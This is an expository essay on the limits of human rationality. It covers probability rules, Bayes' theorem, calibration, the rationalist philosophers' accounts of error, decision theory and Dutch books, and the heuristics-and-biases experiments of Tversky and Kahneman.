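# The limits of human rationality: the ideal of flawless reason and the evidence of systematic error

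## What it means to reason well

People reason rationally to the extent that they form beliefs and make choices as they ought to. *Rationality* (Sosis and Bishop 2013) follows a common division between theoretical rationality, which concerns reasoning that ends in a belief, and practical rationality, which concerns reasoning that ends in an action or an intention to act. According to *Rationality Disputes* (Rysiew 2008), most epistemologists (philosophers who study knowledge) hold that a rational way of forming beliefs is in some sense a proper means of arriving at true ones.

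From the early 1970s, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, and many others after them, reported that people break the rules of logic and probability on a wide range of problems. People who face the same question tend to go wrong in the same direction, so an experimenter can often predict the mistake. Philosophers and psychologists have argued ever since about how to interpret these errors. Human reason may be defective, or it may be sound but people misapply it or misunderstand the questions. It is also possible that the rules are the wrong standard for judging people.

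Samuels, Stich and Faucher (1999), in *Reason and Rationality*, distinguish three projects that are easily confused. The descriptive project is to find out how people reason, the normative project is to find out how they ought to reason, and the evaluative project is to measure actual reasoning against that standard. The argument over human rationality belongs to the evaluative project, so two people who accept every experimental result can still reach opposite conclusions if they hold reasoning to different standards. The word "rational" does not settle which standard to use. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* lists seven meanings of it, ranging from the absence of self-defeating commitments to the sort of effective behaviour found in a bee, and suggests that it may be time to retire the word.

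### The Standard Picture

Psychologists who report errors of reasoning have usually judged reasoning by formal theories. In 1996, the philosopher Edward Stein called the view behind this practice the Standard Picture. It holds that "to be rational is to reason in accordance with principles of reasoning" that rest on logic, probability theory and similar rules. The Brains Blog's *Inquiry under bounds* gives a version in which a rational person has logically consistent beliefs, degrees of confidence that obey the laws of probability, and preferences that satisfy the axioms of the statistician Leonard Savage. One of those axioms implies that someone who prefers tea to coffee and coffee to water should also prefer tea to water.

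The Standard Picture is attractive because its standards are fairly precise and, since mathematical theorems hold everywhere, apply to every possible thinker. This fits an old idea that the norms of reason are universal. According to The Brains Blog, such universality is odd because it holds toddlers, teenagers and toads to the same standards, although their minds work very differently.

The idea that principles of reasoning "rest on" logic and probability also faces a difficulty, because both are branches of mathematics and neither contains instructions about what to believe. Getting from a theorem to advice takes a further step, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that defenders of the picture seldom supply it. Its examples come from Stein, who relies on logic to split a joint claim, so that whoever believes that birds sing and bees waggle should believe each half. He then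 switches to probability theory to combine two claims, without explaining why. The choice matters because logic allows a person who accepts A and accepts B to accept both together, whereas two independent claims with a probability of 0.9 each have a joint probability of only 0.81.

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer, a leading critic of the picture, also argues in *The rationality wars* (2024) that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who laid the foundations of modern decision theory, never presented it as a universal norm for individual decisions. He adds that Savage rejected that reading.

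### Three rules

Most of the dispute is about three rules. The simplest is logical consistency, which requires that a person's beliefs can all be true together. Someone breaks this rule by believing that every shop in town is shut, that the bakery is a shop in town, and that the bakery is open.

Logic can show that a person's beliefs are inconsistent, but it doesn't determine which belief to give up. Sosis and Bishop take an example from the philosopher Gilbert Harman. Mary expects to find a box of Cheerios in the closet, but she looks and sees none. She could restore consistency by deciding that her eyes deceive her, but normally she should give up her belief about what was in the closet. It can even seem reasonable to live with an inconsistency. In the nineteenth century, Newton's theory, together with what astronomers knew about the solar system, implied falsehoods about the orbit of Mercury.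 Sosis and Bishop think it was perfectly rational for a physicist of the time to keep a high degree of confidence in both the theory and the observations. An inconsistency proves that at least one belief is false, but it is weaker evidence that the believer has reasoned badly.

The conjunction rule says that "A and B" can never be more probable than A alone:

P(A and B) ≤ P(A)

A and B together cannot be more probable than A alone, because A can be true either with B or without it. So P(A) = P(A and B) + P(A and not B), and the last term cannot be less than zero. For example, it cannot be more probable that a man is wearing socks and shoes than that he is wearing socks. Stein turns this into the principle of reasoning that one ought not to give A a lower probability than A and B together. The rule is very useful to experimenters because they can catch a violation without knowing any of the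 true probabilities, simply by seeing that someone ranks the joint claim above one of its parts.

Bayes' theorem concerns the effect of evidence. It takes its name from Thomas Bayes, a British cleric whose essay on the subject appeared after his death, and it deals in conditional probabilities. The probability of a hypothesis H given evidence E, written P(H | E), is the probability of H and E together divided by the probability of E. The order of the two letters matters a great deal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003) illustrates this with American deaths in the year 2000. About 8% of people aged 75 or over died that year, but about 57% of those who died were 75 or over. Bayes' theorem is the formula for getting from one kind of number to the other:

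P(H | E) = P(H) × P(E | H) / [P(H) × P(E | H) + P(not H) × P(E | not H)]

The numerator is the probability that the hypothesis is true and the evidence occurs. The denominator adds the probability that the evidence occurs when the hypothesis is false, which gives the total probability of the evidence. P(H) is the prior probability, the probability of the hypothesis before the evidence is considered. When the hypothesis is about a member of a group, the natural prior is often the base rate, which is the share of the group for which the hypothesis is true.

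The standard illustration is a medical test. Suppose that 1 person in 1,000 has a certain disease, that the test wrongly comes back positive for 5% of healthy people, and that it misses nobody who is ill. A person about whom nothing else is known tests positive. The chance that he has the disease is

0.001 × 1 / (0.001 × 1 + 0.999 × 0.05) = 0.001 / 0.05095 ≈ 0.02

or about 2%. Counting people makes it easier to see why. Of 1,000 people, one is ill and tests positive. Of the 999 who are healthy, 5% test positive too, which is about 50. So there are about 51 positive results, and only one of them belongs to someone with the disease.

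The test is still informative, because it raises the chance of disease about twentyfold, from 0.1% to 2%. The resulting probability is low only because the initial one was so low. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Bayes' Theorem* makes the same point with a drug test that raises the probability that a man uses heroin from 3% to about 23%. The result is strong new evidence against him, but he is still probably innocent. One mistake here is to confuse the strength of the new evidence with the strength of the whole case. Many people, including medical staff, get the disease problem wrong.

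Sosis and Bishop point out that the assumption that the test misses nobody is necessary, because the problem can't be solved without some figure for missed cases. But the exact figure makes little difference. If the test caught only 80% of the sick, the chance of disease after a positive result would be about 1.6%.

Like the conjunction rule, Bayes' theorem is a piece of mathematics. Turning it into a rule for changing one's mind requires a further principle, which philosophers call conditionalization. When a person learns E for certain, her new confidence in H should equal her previous confidence in H given E.

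### Bias and noise

People can depart from a rule in two ways. A bias is an error that leans the same way across many judgements. Noise is random scatter in judgements that ought to agree. In Nesterak's *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’*, Kahneman describes bias as the average of the errors and noise as their variability, and gives the equation that connects them:

mean squared error = bias² + noise²

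An extract in Character Lab's *Noise*, from the book of the same name by Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, describes an exercise in which the reader tries to time five laps of exactly ten seconds on a stopwatch without looking at it. Suppose the laps come out at 9.1, 9.2, 9.3, 9.4 and 9.5 seconds. Their average is 9.3, so the bias is −0.7 seconds. The noise is the scatter around that average, which has a standard deviation of about 0.14 seconds. Squaring the bias and the standard deviation gives 0.49 and 0.02, which add up to a mean squared error of 0.51, nearly all of it from bias.

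Noise exists only in the spread of many judgements, but an investigator can measure it without knowing the right answer. If some judges give one month and others seven years for the same crime, sentencing is noisy, whatever the just sentence would be. Calling sentences too harsh on average, however, requires a view about the correct sentence, and calling human reasoning biased requires a view about correct reasoning. The dispute over standards is therefore much more about bias than about noise.

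Bias is also more troubling than scattered error for anyone who thinks well of human reason. A person who knows all the right rules will still make scattered mistakes when tired or distracted, but a mistake that most people make in the same direction needs another explanation. Even so, a regular error does not prove that a person has the wrong rules. Someone who knows how to add, but keeps forgetting the digits he carried when he sums long columns in his head, will get totals that are always too low.

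### Coherence, accuracy and calibration

Logical consistency, the conjunction rule and Bayes' theorem all test coherence, which is how well a person's judgements agree with one another under the rules of logic and probability. Accuracy is how well judgements agree with the facts. The psychologist Kenneth Hammond introduced this distinction into the study of judgement and called accuracy "correspondence". According to *The uses and abuses of the coherence* (Polonioli, 2015), later writers caused much confusion by stretching "correspondence" to include speed, economy of effort and even reproductive success.

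A person can have coherence without much accuracy, or the reverse. In a desert where it almost never rains, one forecaster might give rain tomorrow a 90% chance and no rain a 10% chance. These numbers are coherent but badly wrong. Another might give rain 5% and no rain 90%. Her numbers are incoherent because they don't add up to 100%, but they are far closer to the truth. Sosis and Bishop mention a man who is convinced that he is Napoleon and arranges all his other beliefs to fit. Coherence does not require him to notice the evidence of his senses. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, meeting one of these standards can even get in the way of meeting the other.

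Accuracy can also be measured in several ways, and which measure matters depends on what the judgement is for. The medical test described above gives the right result for about 95% of the people who take it and identifies everyone who is ill, yet only 2% of its positive results are correct. A doctor who ignored the test and declared everyone healthy would be right more often, for about 99.9% of people, but would find no one who needed treatment.

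A single outcome can hardly show that a judgement made with a degree of confidence was wrong. If someone gives a statement a 70% chance and it turns out false, 70% may still have been exactly the right probability. Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips (1976), in *Calibration of Probabilities*, explain how to check such judgements in bulk. If a person is well calibrated, 80% of the statements to which she gives a probability of 80% will turn out true in the long run. If only 70% of them are true, she is overconfident, and if 95% are true, she is underconfident. If she assigned 70% to 10,000 unrelated statements and only 25 proved true, her judgement would plainly be faulty.

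Good calibration does not require much knowledge. In a place where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who announces a 30% chance every morning will be perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts won't help anyone decide when to take an umbrella. A good forecaster also has to tell the wet days from the dry ones. Coherence does not guarantee calibration either. Dawid proved in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* that a coherent person who updates by Bayes' theorem must expect to be well calibrated, but her forecasts may still turn out to be poorly calibrated.

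### Judging the answer and judging the thinker

Assessing a judgement is different from assessing the mental process that produced it. In *Ending the Rationality Wars*, Samuels, Stich and Bishop insist on this distinction and combine it with four standards to get eight kinds of evaluation. A physician who answers "2%" to the disease problem because she always guesses low has reached the right answer by a bad method. Her colleague, who applies Bayes' theorem and tells every patient with a positive result that they are probably healthy, will be wrong about one patient in 51, even though his method is sound.

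A wrong answer does not prove that a person lacks the right rules for reasoning. Many writers borrow the linguist Noam Chomsky's distinction between competence, the rules a mind has, and performance, how it uses them when it is tired, distracted or confused. Someone who knows grammar can still utter an ungrammatical sentence. On what Samuels and colleagues call the pessimistic interpretation of the experiments, people make mistakes about probability because they lack the right rules and use simpler ones instead.

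### The positions

Philosophers and psychologists disagree about how well people reason. Rationalist philosophers held that reason goes wrong only when people misuse it. Psychologists in the heuristics-and-biases tradition of Tversky and Kahneman hold that people often judge by heuristics, rules of thumb that use only part of the available information or computation, and that these lead to systematic error. Some philosophers, among them L. Jonathan Cohen, reply that no experiment could show ordinary people to be irrational, because human reasoning sets its own standard. Gigerenzer and other defenders of ecological rationality judge a rule of thumb by how well it works in the environment where people use it, and think that many work very well. Defenders of resource rationality ask whether a mind makes the best use of its limited time and computing power, and regard some errors as a consequence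 of doing so. These views differ over whether the Standard Picture is the right standard for humans, whether the errors lie in competence or only in performance, and how far results from laboratory puzzles apply to judgement elsewhere.

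## The rationalist view that reason used properly does not err

René Descartes, Baruch Spinoza and Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz, the best-known rationalist philosophers of the seventeenth century, held that a person who uses reason properly will not arrive at a falsehood. They also thought that people make many mistakes, and each explained how these come about. Twentieth-century decision theorists described a different ideal, an agent whose preferences and probabilities never conflict. Experiments on human error bear differently on these ideals.

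### Descartes on the cause of error

In *Meditations on First Philosophy* (1641, translated 2004), Descartes sets out to doubt whatever he can and rebuild his knowledge from what survives. He finds that he cannot doubt his own existence while he is thinking about it, and from this he draws the general rule that whatever he perceives clearly and distinctly is true. He calls a perception clear when it is present and open to an attentive mind, and distinct when it is also so sharply separated from other perceptions that every part of it is clear. Someone in severe pain perceives the pain very clearly, but often not distinctly, because people tend to confuse the pain with an obscure judgement about what is happening in the sore spot.

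The rule needs a defence, because a powerful God might have made Descartes in such a way that he goes wrong even when he adds two and three. In the Third Meditation he therefore argues that a perfect God exists, from the premise that his idea of an infinite being must have a cause with at least as much reality as the idea represents. The Fourth Meditation is meant to get from God to the rule. Ragland and Fulmer, in *The Fourth Meditation and Cartesian Circles*, set out the reasoning in five steps, which come to this:

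1. God does not deceive, because the wish to deceive comes from malice or weakness and a perfect being has neither.
2. People have their faculty of judgement from God.
3. So this faculty never leads them into error as long as they use it correctly.
4. They use it correctly when they assent to what they clearly and distinctly perceive.
5. So whatever they clearly and distinctly perceive is true.

The first two steps seem to imply that people could never be mistaken, because a truthful God made their faculty of judgement. Yet Descartes admits that "I am greatly given to errors". This is the theological problem of evil, applied to false beliefs. He needs an account of error that clears God of blame and explains what it means to use the faculty correctly.

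Descartes explains error by saying that every judgement involves two faculties, the intellect and the will. The intellect puts ideas before the mind but does not affirm or deny anything, so strictly speaking it can't be in error. The will affirms and denies, and it can also hold back. Every created intellect is finite, and there is much it does not understand. But Descartes finds no limit to the will, since a person can affirm or deny any proposition, whether or not he understands it. People go wrong because the will reaches further than the intellect and they don't restrain it from judging matters they don't understand.

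Descartes gives an example from his own inquiry. When he asked whether he existed, he understood the matter so well that he could not help judging that he did, although nothing outside him forced him to. But when he asks whether his mind and body are the same thing, he has not yet found a convincing reason for either answer. If he gave one anyway, he would be at fault even if it happened to be right, because he would have reached the truth by luck, like the physician who gets the disease problem right because she always guesses low.

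Descartes concludes that a person can avoid error by withholding judgement on anything she does not perceive clearly and distinctly. No one can understand everything, but he thinks anyone can remember to hold back and, through attentive and repeated meditation, make a habit of it. Even when a probable conjecture pulls him one way, realising that it is only a conjecture is enough to push him the other way.

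This would be paralysing as advice for daily life, since nobody perceives clearly and distinctly that their bread is free of poison. Mattey (2011), in *Lecture Notes on Meditation Four*, notes that Descartes limited his account to "speculative truths" and excluded faith and the conduct of life. Descartes added this restriction after reading an objection by the theologian Antoine Arnauld.

The philosopher Pierre Gassendi objected to Descartes's account of the will. He thought that the intellect determines what the will does, so people cannot simply decide to withhold judgment on something that looks true to them. Descartes replied that people would then be unable to guard against persisting in error, though Gassendi himself admitted that they can. The reply is not decisive, because Gassendi could answer that people stop to check only when something, such as the memory of an earlier mistake,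 gives them a reason to.

Much also depends on the fourth step, that assent to a clear and distinct perception counts as correct use. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Descartes' Epistemology*, this step rests on Descartes' view that people cannot help assenting to such perceptions. People are to blame for errors that come from misusing their free will. If they went wrong where their nature left them no choice, God would be to blame, and a perfect God would not allow that. But Mattey quotes a 1645 letter in which Descartes says that people can, absolutely speaking, withhold assent even from a truth they clearly perceive, if they think it good to show their freedom in this way. That makes it less obvious that God alone would be to blame.

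### The Cartesian circle

Arnauld also raised the most famous objection to the whole argument. People can be sure that God exists only because they clearly and distinctly perceive it, but according to Descartes they can be sure that such perceptions are true only because God exists. *The Cartesian Circle*, a selection from the objections to the *Meditations* and Descartes' replies, also contains a related complaint from other critics. An atheist can see that the angles of a triangle add up to two right angles, so he seems not to need God to know it.

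Descartes' reply depends on the difference between perceiving something clearly now and remembering that one did so earlier. A geometer cannot doubt the proof about the triangle while she is following it. Later, when she remembers only the conclusion, she may wonder whether her mind is of a kind that goes wrong even about what seems most evident. If she knows that God exists and does not deceive, she can dismiss this worry and rely on her memory. An atheist cannot, so Descartes denies that the atheist's awareness of the theorem is true knowledge. On this account the proof of God begins from premises that a person cannot help accepting while she attends to them, rather than from the general rule.

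This avoids the circle, but she will eventually stop attending to the proof of God as well, and the doubt can then return. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares her to Sisyphus, who has to push his boulder up the hill again each time it rolls down. It also describes a solution by Newman and Nelson, who think repeated meditation is meant to make God's existence self-evident. Any attempt to doubt it would then defeat itself at once, as an attempt to doubt one's own existence does. Other interpreters hold that some truths, including the premises of the proof, were never open to doubt. They have to explain why Descartes allows doubt about "two and three make five" but not about the principle that a cause has at least as much reality as its effect, which is hardly more obvious.

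Whether Descartes's argument is circular may depend on his aim. Ragland and Fulmer take four readings of that aim from the philosopher Gary Hatfield, and only one makes the argument circular. On that reading, Descartes wants to prove that reason reaches the truth about the world, and the burden of proof is on reason. On the other readings his aim is more modest, such as showing that nobody has a good reason to doubt what is clear and distinct, and using reason to answer a doubt is not circular. Hatfield thinks the Fourth Meditation favours the ambitious reading, because Descartes has already ruled out a deceiving God by the end of the Third. Ragland and Fulmer reply that the doubt remained at that point, because Descartes had not yet explained how a truthful God could permit any error.

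The ambitious project looks hopeless, since anyone who distrusts all reasoning will distrust this reasoning too. The modest one is more promising, but it still depends on the proof of God. A reader who rejects the premise about causes can still accept the advice to withhold judgement, but no longer has a guarantee that clear and distinct perceptions are true.

### Spinoza and Leibniz

Spinoza agreed that proper reasoning does not go wrong, but he did not think that error comes from misusing the will, because he did not believe in a separate faculty of will. In his view, every idea contains an affirmation. To think of a winged horse is to affirm wings of a horse, and someone with no other idea in his mind would take the horse to be really there. He thought that people who say they are suspending judgement have merely noticed that they do not understand the matter well enough. If he is right,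 no one can follow Descartes' rule simply by deciding to.

In Spinoza's *Ethics Part 2, Of the Nature and Origin of the Mind*, error is the lack of knowledge that fragmentary or confused ideas involve. His example is the sun, which looks about two hundred feet away. People err when the sun looks this near and they know neither its true distance nor why it looks so near. The appearance alone is not an error, and after they learn the distance, the sun looks just as close but no longer misleads them.

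Spinoza calls an idea adequate when, roughly, it is evidently true and the mind that has it also has everything needed to explain it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Spinoza's Epistemology and Philosophy of Mind* (2022), he traces all falsity to what he calls imagination, which includes sense experience, hearsay and memory. When the sun warms a hand, the resulting idea mixes up the nature of the sun with the state of the hand. Habit links such ideas haphazardly. A soldier who sees hoofprints in the sand thinks of a horseman and then war, while a farmer thinks of a plough and then a field.

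Reason starts instead from "common notions", ideas of features that all bodies share, such as taking up space. The mixing does no harm here because these features are the same in the sun as in the hand. Spinoza adds that whatever follows from adequate ideas is also adequate, so a person who starts from common notions and reasons correctly will not reach a falsehood. But she can still go wrong by combining an adequate idea with a confused one.

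Spinoza illustrates the different kinds of knowledge with the problem of finding a number that stands to 3 as 2 stands to 1. Tradesmen multiply 2 by 3 and divide by 1, which gives 6. Some use this rule because a teacher told them to or because it has worked before, and others because they know Euclid's proof. With numbers this small, anyone can simply see the answer. The tradesman who trusts his teacher is as accurate as the one who knows the proof, but Spinoza credits only the one who knows the proof with reason.

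Spinoza does not need Descartes' separate guarantee, because he holds that whoever has a true idea knows that it is true. A mistaken person may have no doubts, but Spinoza does not count that as certainty. However, a person without doubts may be unable to tell whether he is certain or merely lacks doubt. It is also unclear how much adequate knowledge people can have. If it required a grasp of all of a thing's causes, the standard would be, in the philosopher Jonathan Bennett's phrase, "stratospherically high". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that people can instead understand a thing's essence through God, its first cause, without tracing the endless series of causes that came before the thing.

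Leibniz blamed much error on language. In *The Logic of Leibniz*, Couturat (2012) quotes Leibniz's plan for a "universal writing" in which people "could calculate in every sort of matter", as they already do in algebra. Fixed symbols would replace vague words and make a mistake in reasoning as easy to see as a mistake in a sum. In a passage reproduced on the quotation site Today in Science History, Leibniz predicts that every fallacy will be "nothing but an error of calculation". Two philosophers who disagree will then say "Let us calculate" and sit down, pen in hand, with no more need to argue than two accountants.

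This would work only if both sides started from the same premises. Suppose two doctors apply Bayes' theorem to the medical test described earlier. One believes 1 person in 1,000 has the disease, and so gives a patient with a positive result a 2% chance of being ill. The other believes it is 1 in 100 and gets about 17%. Each can check the other's calculation and find no mistake. To settle their dispute, they would have to find out how many people actually have the disease.

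### A separate thesis about experience

"Rationalism" also means the view that some knowledge does not come from the senses. Descartes held this view too. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thought that the mind has innate ideas of mathematics, logic and metaphysics. He referred to Plato's story in which Socrates questions a slave boy about geometry until the boy finds truths in his own mind that he had not known were there.

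The two doctrines support each other in Descartes' work because he thinks that the ideas of the intellect are distinct and those of the senses are mostly confused. But a person can hold either doctrine without the other. Someone might think that every idea comes from experience and still believe that correct reasoning from true premises never misleads. Someone else might think that children are born knowing geometry but are bad at drawing inferences. Adults' mistakes about probabilities are therefore not evidence for or against innate ideas.

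### From certainty to consistency

Descartes' rule is of little use to someone who has to act on a conjecture. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace offered such a person a method in his *Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (1814). He imagined an intelligence that knew every force in nature and the position of every object, and so would be uncertain of nothing. Human beings fall far short of this and must rely on probability, which Laplace described as good sense reduced to calculation. He didn't think people calculate well by nature. The essay's chapter on illusions in estimating probabilities includes the example of lottery players who bet on numbers because they have not come up for a long time.

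In *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), von Neumann and Morgenstern added a precise account of preference. Suppose a woman prefers tea to coffee and coffee to water. If tea has the value 1 and water the value 0, and she is indifferent between coffee and a gamble with a 70% chance of tea and a 30% chance of water, then coffee has the value 0.7. These values are called utilities. The expected utility of a gamble is the average of the utilities of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Von Neumann and Morgenstern showed that if a person's preferences among gambles meet certain conditions, there are utilities for which she always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility.

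In the usual modern version there are four conditions:

- She can compare any two gambles.
- If she prefers X to Y and Y to Z, she prefers X to Z.
- If she prefers X to Y and Y to Z, some gamble between X and Z is exactly as good to her as Y.
- If she prefers X to Y, she still prefers X when each of them is only a part of a larger gamble that is otherwise the same.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern took the probabilities as given. Savage, in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), showed how to recover them from a person's choices. If she would rather win £10 in the event of rain than win £10 if a coin lands heads, she treats rain as more probable than heads. Savage proved that anyone whose preferences satisfy his axioms chooses as if she had definite probabilities P for the possible states of the world and definite utilities U for the outcomes, and always picked the act with the highest expected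 utility:

expected utility of an act = sum over all states of P(state) × U(outcome of the act in that state)

Savage thought the theory fit only for small worlds, in which a person knows every possible state and consequence in advance.

Descartes promised truth to those who use their reason properly, but an agent who satisfies Savage's axioms is guaranteed only to avoid a certain kind of self-contradiction. Her beliefs are coherent but may be false, like those of a man who is convinced that he is Napoleon.

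### Money pumps and Dutch books

A common argument for being consistent in this way is that inconsistent people can be exploited. Suppose a man has circular preferences, so that he prefers tea to coffee, coffee to water and water to tea. He has a glass of water and will pay a penny to exchange his drink for one he prefers. A trader sells him coffee for the water and a penny, then tea for the coffee and a penny, and then water for the tea and a penny. He now has water again but is three pence poorer, and the trader can start over. Philosophers call this arrangement a money pump.

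One objection is that the man might see what is coming and refuse to trade. Philosophers have designed more elaborate money pumps to catch someone who looks ahead, but these rely on further assumptions about how he plans. The argument is also aimed at preferences that run in a circle. A man who prefers tea to coffee and coffee to water, but cannot compare tea with water, breaks the rule too but is harder to exploit.

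The corresponding argument about probabilities uses a Dutch book, a set of bets that guarantees a loss. Frank Ramsey described the idea in a 1926 essay, and Bruno de Finetti developed it in the 1930s. They measured a person's confidence in a statement by the price she considers fair for a bet that pays 1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. She should be willing to buy or sell the bet at that price.

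Suppose that a woman prices a bet on "A and B" at 0.40 and a bet on A at 0.30. This violates the conjunction rule. A bookmaker sells her the bet on "A and B" for 0.40 and buys the bet on A from her for 0.30. She is 0.10 down before anything has happened. The rest depends on which statements turn out to be true:

| Outcome | Prices | She collects on "A and B" | She pays out on A | Her total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
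| A and B are both true | −0.10 | +1 | −1 | −0.10 |
| A is true and B is false | −0.10 | 0 | −1 | −1.10 |
| A is false | −0.10 | 0 | 0 | −0.10 |

She loses at least 0.10 whatever happens, because whenever she collects on "A and B" she must also pay out on A. The same pair of bets guarantees a loss whenever she prices "A and B" above A, and her minimum loss is the difference between the two prices.

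If a person's betting prices obey the laws of probability, no finite set of bets at those prices can guarantee her a loss. By her own probabilities, each bet has an expected gain of zero, so any combination of them does too. A combination that lost money in every possible case would have a negative expected gain.

Critics reply that a person can decline to bet, and that losing money is a practical problem that does not show anything is wrong with her beliefs. She might also regard each bet as fair on its own but reject the two together. Defenders of the argument say the loss reveals a flaw in how she values the bets. A bet on A pays whenever a bet on "A and B" pays, and in some other cases too, so it is a mistake to offer to sell the bet on A for less, even if she never actually bets. Whether such mistakes harm people in practice is a separate question.

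### What experiments could refute

Evidence that people often err, even predictably, does not refute any of the rationalists. Spinoza would expect regular errors, because he held that confused ideas follow from their causes by the same necessity as adequate ones. Everyone, for example, sees the sun as closer than it is.

To refute Descartes, an experimenter would have to find someone who clearly and distinctly perceived a falsehood. Suppose a participant judges "A and B" more probable than A and says she is certain. Descartes could reply that she assented before she had perceived the matter distinctly, and no experiment can rule this out unless there is some way to recognise a distinct perception other than by its truth. But a person can follow Descartes's rule only if she can tell, at the time, whether she perceives something distinctly or merely feels sure of it, and experimenters can test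 how well people do this. If careful people with plenty of time were often certain of wrong answers, reason might still never err when properly used, but they could not rely on their certainty to tell them when they were using it properly. That finding would also be a problem for Spinoza, who relies on a difference between certainty and the mere absence of doubt.

Leibniz's project can be tested in a different way. If experiments found that people make as many mistakes with symbols as with words, or that they still disagree after checking every calculation, this would count against his hope of ending disputes, though it would not show that a correct calculation can lead from true premises to a false conclusion.

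Experiments can refute the claim that people actually choose as the axioms of decision theory require, and some users of the theory relied on that claim. Gigerenzer retells a story by the philosopher John Searle about a Pentagon official who defended the bombing of North Vietnam by drawing two curves on a blackboard. The official said that a rational enemy would have to give up at the point where the curves crossed, but the North Vietnamese kept fighting. The economist Milton Friedman made a weaker claim, that people behave as if they maximised expected utility, whatever their actual thought processes. This claim can also be tested, and Gigerenzer cites a 2014 review by a group of economists who found that utility functions had little or no power to predict new choices.

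It is much harder for an experiment to refute the axioms as a standard of how people ought to choose. A problem devised by the French economist Maurice Allais illustrates the difficulty. In Savage's version, someone draws one of a hundred numbered tickets and wins a prize in dollars:

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | 500,000 | 500,000 | 500,000 |
| Gamble 2 | 0 | 2,500,000 | 500,000 |
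| Gamble 3 | 500,000 | 500,000 | 0 |
| Gamble 4 | 0 | 2,500,000 | 0 |

Many people prefer gamble 1 to gamble 2, because it makes them rich for certain, and gamble 4 to gamble 3, because the prize is much larger and the chance of winning only slightly smaller. Together, these preferences violate Savage's axioms. Within each pair, both gambles give the same prize on tickets 12 to 100, and on the remaining tickets gamble 1 is identical to gamble 3 and gamble 2 to gamble 4. Savage himself first chose gambles 1 and 4, but after arranging the prizes by ticket number he decided that he had made a mistake and switched from gamble 4 to gamble 3. Allais thought that the original choices were reasonable and that the theory was at fault. The two men agreed about what people choose, so more experiments of the same kind could not have settled their disagreement.

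## The heuristics-and-biases view that human judgement errs systematically

Most of Tversky and Kahneman's early experiments deal with judgements of probability rather than choices like those that divided Allais and Savage. In *Judgment under Uncertainty*, Tversky and Kahneman (1974) proposed that people judge probabilities with a few heuristics, each of which replaces a difficult task with a simpler one. They thought that these rules of thumb are usually quite useful but sometimes lead to "severe and systematic errors".

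They compared this with judging distance by eye. The more sharply someone sees an object, the closer it looks. This rule is useful because, within any one scene, distant things do look less sharp than near ones. But mist blurs everything, so people tend to overestimate distances when visibility is poor and underestimate them when it is good. Anyone who knows the rule and the visibility can predict the direction of the error.

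Tversky and Kahneman described three heuristics, which they named representativeness, availability and anchoring. Several of the resulting errors persisted when the experimenters rewarded correct answers, so Tversky and Kahneman did not attribute the errors to wishful thinking or carelessness.

### Representativeness and base rates

Someone who judges by representativeness estimates the probability that a person or thing belongs to a class by how closely it resembles a typical member. This often works, because typical things tend to be common. It fails when something affects the probability but not the resemblance. Suppose a neighbour describes Steve as shy, helpful and tidy, with a passion for detail. He sounds like a librarian. But there are many more farmers than librarians, which raises the probability that Steve is a farmer without making him resemble one any more closely.

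Kahneman and Tversky (1972), in *On the Psychology of Prediction*, tested whether people neglect base rates. They told 85 people that psychologists had written short descriptions of 30 engineers and 70 lawyers. They told another 86 that there were 70 engineers and 30 lawyers. Everyone read the same five descriptions, supposedly drawn at random from the hundred, and judged how likely each man was to be an engineer. They promised participants a bonus for answers close to those of a panel of experts.

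The design is clever because nobody needs to know how well a description fits engineers. Bayes' theorem can be written in terms of odds:

odds after the description = odds before it × P(description | engineer) / P(description | lawyer)

The last fraction is the same for both groups, so it cancels when the second group's odds are divided by the first's. The first group starts from odds of 30/70 and the second from 70/30, so for every description the second group's final odds should be (70/30) / (30/70), or about 5.4, times the first group's. If the first group gives a man a 50% chance of being an engineer, the second should give him about 84%.

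The two groups gave nearly the same answers. Across the five descriptions, the average estimate was 50% in the first group and 55% in the second. One description was of Dick, an able and well-liked man of 30, and contained nothing to suggest either profession, so the right answers were 30% and 70%. The median answer was 50% in both groups. Yet when the experimenters asked about a man chosen at random and gave no description, people correctly answered 30% and 70%, which shows that they could use a base rate but set it aside when given even a worthless description.

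The difference between 50% and 55% was statistically significant, so people did not ignore the base rates completely. In *A Perspective on Judgment and Choice* (2003), Kahneman called the neglect of explicitly stated base rates a fragile finding, but he considered neglect more robust when people have to rank several outcomes and nobody reminds them of the base rates.

In one example, Kahneman and Tversky gave 114 graduate students in psychology a sketch of Tom W., an invented graduate student who was intelligent and orderly but had little creativity and little sympathy for other people. The students ranked nine fields by how likely Tom was to be studying them. More than 95% put computer science above humanities and education, although a separate group estimated that humanities and education had about three times as many students. The average rankings almost exactly matched those of people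 who had ranked the fields by Tom's similarity to a typical student in each (a correlation of 0.97). The psychology students had been told that the sketch came from personality tests taken in high school, and they expected predictions based on such tests to be right only 23% of the time.

### Small samples

A sample's resemblance to its population does not depend on the sample's size, so people who judge by representativeness would be expected to overlook size too. Tversky and Kahneman illustrated this with a problem about a town with two hospitals. About 45 babies are born each day in the larger hospital and about 15 in the smaller. Roughly half of all babies are boys, but the share varies from day to day. The problem is to decide which hospital has more days in a year on which over 60% of the babies are boys.

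Of 95 students, 53 said that the numbers would be about the same, 21 chose the larger hospital and 21 chose the smaller. The right answer is the smaller hospital, because a small sample is more likely to stray far from 50%. If each birth is like the toss of a fair coin, the smaller hospital would average about 55 such days a year and the larger one about 25.

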